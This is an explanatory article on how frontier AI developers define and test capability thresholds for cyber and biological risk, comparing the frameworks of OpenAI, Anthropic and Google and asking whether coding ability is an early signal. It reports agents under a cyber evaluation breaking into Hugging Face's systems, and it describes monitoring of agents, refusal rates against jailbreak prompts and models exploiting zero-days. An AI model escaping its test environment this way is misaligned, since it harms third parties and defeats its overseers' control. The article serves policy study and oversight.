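# Coding ability as a threshold for cyber and biological risk: how capability thresholds for frontier AI models are defined and tested

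## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers publish such thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Most cover two dangers: a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

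Evaluators cannot test for cyber or biological harm by letting it happen, so they measure safer proxies, such as the ability to write software, and infer the risk from those. A model that can navigate a large program, change it and check its own work has much of what an attacker needs to find flaws in one. It is far less clear how much the same skill would help someone trying to grow a virus.

### The basic terms

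A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones in existence, so the models that qualify change over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples, but neither would qualify now. A current example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, which are programs it can operate, such as a command line or a web browser. Given a bug report, a chatbot suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

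Uplift is the extra success that a person or group gains from using a model, compared with working without it. Suppose 100 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure with only the internet to help them, and 20 finish it. Another 100 have a model as well, and 32 finish. The uplift is 12 percentage points. That figure depends on what the first group is allowed to use, and developers disagree about what that should be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body, describes two choices. A developer can compare its models with what was available at a fixed date, as Anthropic did with 2023 for its initial assessments, but it may then be held back while less careful rivals go ahead. Or it can compare each model with whatever is already available, which can lead to "risk creep". If ten releases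 each add one point of uplift, they add ten points in total, even though no single release looks alarming.

A threat model describes how someone could cause harm, including who acts, what steps they must complete, and which step an AI model could make easier. For example, a small group with undergraduate biology training might try to make a known pathogen but be unable to work out why its experiments fail. A model that diagnoses failed experiments would make that step easier, but the group would still need materials, equipment and a means of release. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures the attacker on a ladder below a gate. The attacker's money, training and equipment are existing rungs, a model adds a few more, and the harm becomes feasible once the ladder reaches the gate. The same model can therefore matter a great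 deal to a well-equipped laboratory but very little to a novice without one.

A safeguard makes a harm less likely even though the model has the ability to contribute to it. A common example is a classifier, a separate detector that screens requests and answers and blocks those about weapons.

### From acceptable harm to a test score

The word "threshold" has three meanings in this field. A risk threshold limits how much expected harm is acceptable, measured by likelihood and severity. Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. An indicative threshold is a score on one test that an evaluator treats as evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached the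 capability threshold.

In practice, developers use a capability threshold as a proxy for a risk threshold, and a test score as a proxy for the capability threshold, because the risk itself is hard to measure. For example, Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon with its system's instructions. If we read this as one chance in ten thousand per year, the company could check a model against the limit only if it knew how many groups will try in a year and how much the model raises each group's chance of success. If five groups try, the model may add no more than about one chance in fifty thousand to each attempt. No trial with a few hundred volunteers could detect a difference that small, and nobody knows whether the right number of groups is five, fifty or none.

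So the company assesses the model instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by the independent evaluation group METR, quotes OpenAI's lower biological threshold, which is roughly the point at which a model gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. This threshold doesn't depend on how many attackers there are, how determined they are, or what police and health services might do to stop them.

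Even this narrower question is unsafe to test directly, because the full experiment would mean helping novices make a weapon. OpenAI instead uses several proxies, which are safe, practical tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. One is TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published with the model. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. Every question describes an experiment that went wrong, and the model has to identify the error. Twelve other experts took the test. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold, and Astra scored 48.44%.

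Linking the 36.4% figure to a one-in-ten-thousand chance takes a lot of reasoning. With twelve experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. A correct short answer does not show that a novice could carry out the correction in the lab, or that troubleshooting was what held novices back. Low scores are easier to interpret, since a model that cannot spot an error is unlikely to be much help to someone who made it. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it said that its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either.

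Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the routes from a model to the harm, then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. In 2024 they thought that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A company that doesn't estimate risk may also set its cyber threshold at a much higher or lower level of risk than its biological one without knowing it, because levels of ability can't be compared across the two fields the way expected deaths or dollars lost can.

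Risk thresholds are hard to use directly because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stay under a threshold has a motive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues conclude that decisions should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and that risk thresholds should help to set them. This argument would weaken if risk estimates improved. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a risk threshold should be worded so that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on the same model. This is a good check on the wording of capability thresholds too.

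Regulators also use a cruder measure than ability, the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Computation is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a less direct indicator of harm than ability is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models for closer examination.

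### Where the practice came from

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. The appeal of this "if-then" form is that a developer can commit to dealing with a danger that does not exist yet, without introducing the safeguards years too early. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

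At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which had capability thresholds.

The frameworks now also have a legal basis. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

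Anthropic, the first company to make this promise, has since loosened it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It reasons that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. Even if that is right, a threshold whose strictest consequences depend on what competitors do is weaker than the one Anthropic announced in 2023.

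### What a crossing triggers

A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold if safeguards make the remaining risk low enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats that acceptable level of remaining risk as a separate threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

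Users notice the limits on use first. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers over the conversation, and reserve the most dangerous abilities for people they have vetted. For instance, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its biological classifiers. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then widen access for defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on prompts designed to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, against 59% for its predecessor. Astra still did not refuse roughly one request in twelve, which is why OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring.

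Monitoring catches some of what refusals miss. It also covers the model's own conduct, since an agent with strong cyber skills can do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI's system for its research runs starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored.

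Neither measure helps if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitors. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include protection of the weights. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model and tightened access to them.

A developer sometimes has to wait because its safeguards are not ready. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its research environment. Then, on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model that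 had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures that followed, including a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. The threshold clearly changed what the company did, but the serious break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how much delay the threshold would have caused alone.

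OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security. Developers risk disrupting such work for little benefit if they set a threshold too low, and leaving a dangerous model without safeguards if they set it too high.

### The evaluator's tasks

An evaluator starts with the threat model and turns it into a threshold precise enough to test. The evaluator then identifies early signals, which are measurements that should change before a model gains the dangerous ability. Candidates include coding scores and the length of software task that a model can finish alone.

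The cyber and biological tests follow, usually from cheap to expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a common progression. Evaluators first compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe. If the new model is stronger, they test whether it removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of the threat scenario, with some participants using the model and others working without it. In practice, evaluators often run these stages in parallel or repeat them.

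The evaluator then has to check whether the test results are valid. A low score may reflect a refusal or a poor choice of tools, and a high score may come from answers the model saw in training. No one can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold until these checks are done, and even then the evidence usually conflicts. The last task is to date the crossing, because a model may have had the ability before the developer announced it.

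## Writing a threshold that can be tested

An evaluator testing a threshold needs to know whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and what they could do without it. Many published thresholds leave at least one of these unspecified. Developers write thresholds by starting from a harm and working backwards to the ability that would make it feasible.

### From a harm to a bottleneck

A developer has to decide how bad a harm must be to warrant a threshold. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic uses two definitions. Its scaling policy addresses the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and gives no number. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage, according to its *System Card*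 (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that bar but not OpenAI's.

OpenAI sets a threshold only when several conditions besides the size of the harm are met. The company must be able to trace a plausible route from a model to the harm and build tests that track it. The harm must also be impossible to cause with existing tools (OpenAI suggests using those available in 2021), and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear and radiological weapons do not yet meet all the conditions, so OpenAI studies them without setting a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts them under the same thresholds as chemical and biological weapons.

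After choosing a harm, the developer lists what an attacker would have to do to cause it. Google traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to the harm, then defines its threshold as the smallest set of abilities that a model would need. Help with some steps matters far more than help with others. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group has an 80% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 2% chance of completing the fourth. Its overall chance of success is about 1%. A model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to about 1.3%, while a model that raised the hard step from 2% to 20% would raise it to about 10%. Evaluators therefore look for the bottleneck, the step that most limits the attacker.

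In a cyber example, a criminal group wants to disable a country's payment systems for a month. It has to learn what software the target runs, find a flaw, use it to break in, reach critical systems before anyone notices, and do damage faster than the staff can repair it. Ordinary programmers can copy tools for well-known flaws, but a well-defended target has usually fixed those flaws. The group's bottleneck is probably finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A threshold for this group might be that the model enables people with ordinary programming skills to find and exploit zero-days in well-defended systems, which they could not do with the tools of 2021.

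An intelligence agency already employs people who can do that, but it lacks staff time, so the worrying ability for an agency is running many operations at once. OpenAI's two cyber thresholds roughly match these two bottlenecks. High is mostly about scale, and Critical is mostly about unknown flaws in hardened (well-protected) systems.

A cyber threshold should also specify how many attempts the model gets, because an agent can easily repeat a failed step. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, a model given 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Neither OpenAI nor Google specifies a number of attempts or a budget in its cyber thresholds, so two evaluators could test the same model with different budgets and reach opposite conclusions.

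In biology, repeating an attempt is slower and uses up materials. The group from the previous section, which has undergraduate training and a known pathogen in mind, has to obtain materials, produce the agent, confirm that it works and release it, all without attracting attention. If failed experiments stop the group, the threshold should describe practical help for novices who want to make a known agent. A state laboratory can probably do that work already. Its bottleneck may be the judgement to design something new, which few people have, and that would call for a different threshold.

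The choice of bottleneck depends partly on expert opinion. Anthropic lists hands-on laboratory knowledge, the difficulty of acquiring materials and operational constraints among the factors that remain hard to quantify. If the experts choose the wrong bottleneck, a model could cross the threshold without adding much danger, or it could remove the real obstacle without ever crossing the threshold.

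### Compared with what

OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's is the best AI models of 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. The choice of baseline affects the measured uplift. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 volunteers finished a procedure with only the internet, and 32 finished it with a model. If 25 would have finished it with a 2023 model, the uplift is 12 percentage points against OpenAI's or Google's baseline and 7 against Anthropic's.

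A fixed baseline also gets harder to recreate each year. Volunteers in 2026 have used chatbots for years, and search engines now return answers written by models. Even if an evaluator blocks those tools during a trial, volunteers will still know what they have learned from them.

Fixed baselines prevent the risk creep described earlier, in which many small increases add up unnoticed. However, both Google and Anthropic still take other companies' models into account at a later stage. When Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, it considers whether an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already publicly available, reasoning that releasing another would then add little risk. Anthropic permits the same kind of argument in its risk reports, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit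 Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

### The current wording

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, Google's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. The table paraphrases them closely.

| Threshold | Cyber | Biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. | The model gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats. |
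| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human intervention, the model finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and builds working exploits. Or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top US category (Class A). Or, connected to equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new threat without human intervention. |
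| Google, Tracked Capability Level | None | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm at severe scale. |
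| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | None | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | None | The model can stand in for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to new weapons. A well-resourced team could use it to go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. |

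Google's levels in the right-hand column also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's cover biological and chemical weapons, but the company prioritizes biological tests and treats their results as indicators for both.

Nearly all the biological thresholds specify whom the model helps. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model itself does, and Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify an attacker. The difference makes sense because an agent can carry out most of a cyberattack on a computer, whereas a person normally has to do the laboratory work in biology. It also affects testing, because an evaluator can give a model a cyber task and see whether it succeeds, but usually needs human participants to learn how much a model helps a novice in biology.

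Because the cyber thresholds leave people out, it is unclear whether they cover models that make human attackers more capable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objects that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. The wording doesn't give evaluators a quantity to measure. If a model tripled the output of every skilled attacker but needed constant steering, OpenAI could argue that the model had removed a bottleneck to scale, since the threshold treats automation as only one way to do that, or that it had not, since a person still ran every operation.

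The commentary describes the Critical cyber threshold as extremely high. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI gave the original conditions along with a plain-language version, which replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". A long operation in which an attacker stepped in twice would satisfy the second phrase but not the first. "Many" is also open to interpretation, because OpenAI didn't say how many systems would be enough. Its evidence included expert-led work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

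Google's thresholds are even harder for an outsider to apply, because the company does not put a number on "severe" or "significant" harm. It has written specific scenarios for each area of risk, which may resolve much of this ambiguity internally, but it does not publish them in the framework. Two outside evaluators with the same test results could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

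Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Yet cyber ability was the main reason Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic states that this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. A company can therefore withhold a dangerous model without a threshold. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and the policy does not specify a level of cyber ability that they could use to judge whether a later model should be withheld too.

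### When "significant help" covers almost everything

Applying Anthropic's policy to Mythos Preview also exposed a problem with the wording of its biological threshold. The version that took effect in February 2026 set the novel-weapons threshold at the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic conceded that under "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview, and many other models, already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive in general. Under that reading, a model that tidied a team's data and drafted its reports would meet the threshold.

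Anthropic rejected the literal reading, arguing that it did not match the danger the threshold was meant to address and would make the higher threshold redundant. A model that can guide a novice towards a known weapon may well speed up an expert team working on a new one, so almost any model past the lower threshold would be past the higher one too. Anthropic instead took the higher threshold to mean a major jump in what a team could do, comparable to gaining constant access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed that threshold, citing the model's weak open-ended scientific reasoning and poor strategic judgement.

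Seven weeks later, on 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed the text. The July version keeps the new wording.

| Element | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world |
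| Harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated in the threshold | The best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic explained in one line that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". A model now has to provide much more help to cross the threshold, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. A model that could replace a leading specialist in designing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would therefore cross the new threshold, though it might not have crossed the old one.

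The new wording is easier to test, since evaluators can compare a model's work with that of experts with different levels of skill. It also assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. If the main barrier is something else, such as getting materials or doing the practical work, a model could cross the threshold and leave most teams no closer to a weapon. Because the wording includes "end-to-end", a model that replaced the specialist in design but not in deployment would stay below the threshold, even though a team that already had the other skills might need nothing more.

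Anthropic applied a narrow reading of the threshold to a particular model before changing the text, which looks bad even if that reading is sensible. In its favour, it published both readings and announced that it would probably revise the policy. Either verdict would have had little practical effect in this case, because Anthropic was not releasing the model generally, and its commitment at the higher threshold is mainly to extend its existing protections to more uses.

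### From safety levels to arguments

As Anthropic made this description more detailed, it committed itself to less and less about the tests. Its 2023 policy relied on AI Safety Levels, numbered tiers with specific lists of required controls. At first the term referred to both models and safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and the levels to describe the protections.

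The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen beforehand could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It had also struggled to follow the original rules, which called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

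In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The May 2025 edition of its policy still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, published in February 2026, kept the safety levels only as names for protections already in place. For future models, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. At the novel-weapons threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid.

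### Who gets to move the line

A company that writes a threshold, interprets it and runs the tests can change what counts as crossing it whenever a model gets close. It can do this without changing the text, because a phrase like "significant help" is open to interpretation. GovAI welcomed the regular risk reports that version 3 introduced, but pointed out that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The changes have continued, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research that are new since the previous report.

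Anthropic replies that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Its own record lends this some support. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require them, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. Under the original policy, the company would have spent effort on a danger it no longer considered serious. A sceptic would answer that a company would say the same if the safeguards had become inconvenient, and the policy alone cannot show which explanation is right.

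OpenAI is revising its thresholds too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, eleven days after OpenAI had announced that Astra might have reached Critical. OpenAI did not change the threshold before judging the model, though the timing invites that suspicion. Two weeks later it applied the existing threshold and found that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a way to bring in stronger monitoring, alignment work and security throughout training. The old text had no safeguards standard for a Critical model, and under it OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified one.

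Anthropic's argument is much stronger for tests than for definitions. Models improve, answers leak into training data, and a good test from 2024 may be useless by 2026, so a developer that promised to use only that test would learn very little. But the developer can still fix who the attacker is, what the model must enable and what the baseline is. The May 2026 revision shows that Anthropic could be much more exact about all of these while leaving the tests open. A developer could also judge each model under the wording in force when testing began and publish that verdict alongside the verdict under any new wording, so that readers would know whether the new wording had changed the outcome.

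Anthropic accepts that flexibility creates a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, but until such bodies exist, each developer judges its own case.

### Thresholds stated as amounts of risk

A number would be harder to reinterpret. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want developers to derive capability thresholds from an explicit limit on risk. Google's wording comes closest, since "expected harm" usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but Google doesn't give an amount.

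Suppose Google set the limit at ten additional expected deaths a year. A model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 5,000 people from 1% to 1.2% would be at the limit, because 0.2% of 5,000 is ten. If the company later raised the limit to twenty, everyone could see that it had doubled the risk it would accept. Readers can't make that comparison when the wording changes from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute".

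The obstacle is again that risk estimates are unreliable. Careful experts might put the increase anywhere between 0.02 and 2 percentage points, which would mean between one and a hundred expected deaths. Even with an exact limit, nobody could tell which side of it a model was on. Developers probably also avoid such limits because a published figure for acceptable deaths would be hard to defend after an attack.

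Anthropic's policy now requires regular reports on the risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic says these reports quantify risk. But for known chemical and biological weapons, it judged the risk of catastrophe from Mythos Preview to be "very low but not negligible", which could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

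## Using coding ability as an early signal

The most direct tests of a threshold are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI models help novices in a laboratory. A developer can't repeat that for every version of every model, so evaluators also rely on early signals. A good early signal changes before the danger arrives and tracks it closely. Otherwise it may rise for unrelated reasons and cause false alarms, or stay flat while the danger grows and give false reassurance. It must also be practical to measure often.

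Coding tests easily meet the last requirement because a computer can mark them. In the internal coding test that OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes, an agent receives a large codebase from before a change was made, along with a description of that change. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's version works. Realistic cyber tests cost more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lets a model use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in its simulated networks. Laboratory trials cost far more than either, so a cheap signal would save the most money in biology, but coding ability predicts the least there.

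### What coding and hacking have in common

A programmer who fixes a bug in an unfamiliar program reads the code, guesses the cause, runs the program to check, and tries again if the guess was wrong. Someone looking for a security flaw does much the same, except that nobody has reported the flaw yet and it must be one an attacker could use.

Anthropic's own tests show how close finding vulnerabilities is to programming. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran the model in Claude Code, which Anthropic's customers use for ordinary programming. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, hypothesized a flaw, ran the program to test for it, and added debugging code when it needed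 more information. It then either reported a flaw with evidence or concluded that there wasn't one.

Attackers need some skills that ordinary programming doesn't require, such as avoiding detection. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required consistent operation, which lets an attacker do more damage or avoid discovery. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for coding, failed the scenario in OpenAI's tests that was mainly about evading detection.

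Both jobs also require a model to get through many steps without a mistake that it can't repair. Suppose a model gets each step right, or recovers from its error, 98% of the time. It will finish a five-step coding task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step attack only 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will finish the coding task about 98% of the time and the attack 61% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and their failures are not independent, but a small gain on short coding tasks can accompany a much larger gain on long cyberattacks.

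Over longer periods, coding and cyber ability have grown at similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured in expert working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, which AISI describes as a related but broader skill set. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the cyber trend. Adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortened the software doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, though a single model has little influence on such an estimate.

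Coding ability is less convincing as an *early* signal. If the same improvements produce both abilities, they will tend to appear in the same model, and the developer's only warning will come from running the coding tests first. In Anthropic's models, skill at fixing flaws came before skill at exploiting them, but it gave very little notice. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in an experiment where Opus 4.6 had produced two.

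### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from

Anthropic's account supports using coding ability as a signal. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these cyber skills, which were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If this is right, any developer that builds a much better coding agent should expect it to be better at hacking too, even if the developer did not intend that.

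Beren (2026) doubts this in the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*. Beren suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, and that most of the improvement came from that training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well when a computer can check success automatically. Cyberattacks suit it because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

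Anthropic's staff know how they trained the model, whereas Beren is guessing from outside. Still, "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training, because a developer could include security puzzles among thousands of programming exercises without thinking of them as training for attacks.

Public test results fit both accounts. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An earlier version scored close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend. The large gain between the two versions suggests that late training mattered, and developers usually do reinforcement learning late. But reinforcement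 learning on ordinary programming might have had the same effect.

Epoch AI also found that the jump was clear in exploiting flaws but uncertain in finding them, because Anthropic's partners had greatly increased their spending on the search. A gain concentrated in exploitation could come from targeted training or from better general reliability, which would help because building an exploit takes many dependent steps.

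An evaluator can't settle this dispute from outside, so they have to allow for both possibilities. If a developer trains a model directly on security tasks, the model's cyber ability may rise while its coding scores stay the same.

### A flat coding score and a higher cyber rating

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. The model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on OpenAI's internal coding test and on its biology tests. An evaluator who ran cyber tests only after a jump on that coding test would not have run them on this model.

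Other coding results from the same release are more mixed. The table combines scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) with the system card's result on the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve problems in real software projects | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete freelance programming jobs | 76.0% | 81.4% |
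| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work through tasks on a command line | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| OpenAI's cyber range | Carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex barely improved at making correct changes to code, as measured by SWE-Bench Pro, but it became much better at operating a computer through a long series of actions. Attackers' work is closer to the second skill, so command-line and computer-use tests may be better early signals of cyber capability than code-editing tests. One release is not enough to establish this, especially since GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much of the cyber gain came from that training and how much from better computer use.

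The cyber gain is less certain than it looks in percentages, because the range had only fifteen scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, one fewer than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. It treated the model as High as a precaution because it could no longer rule that out once the model had passed the minimum score on all three of its cyber tests.

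OpenAI's classifications also count against using coding as a signal for biology. The company treated earlier models in the GPT-5 series as High in biology but below High in cyber. If coding ability had been the main limit on models in both fields, it would be odd for the High rating in biology to come first.

### Biology on a computer

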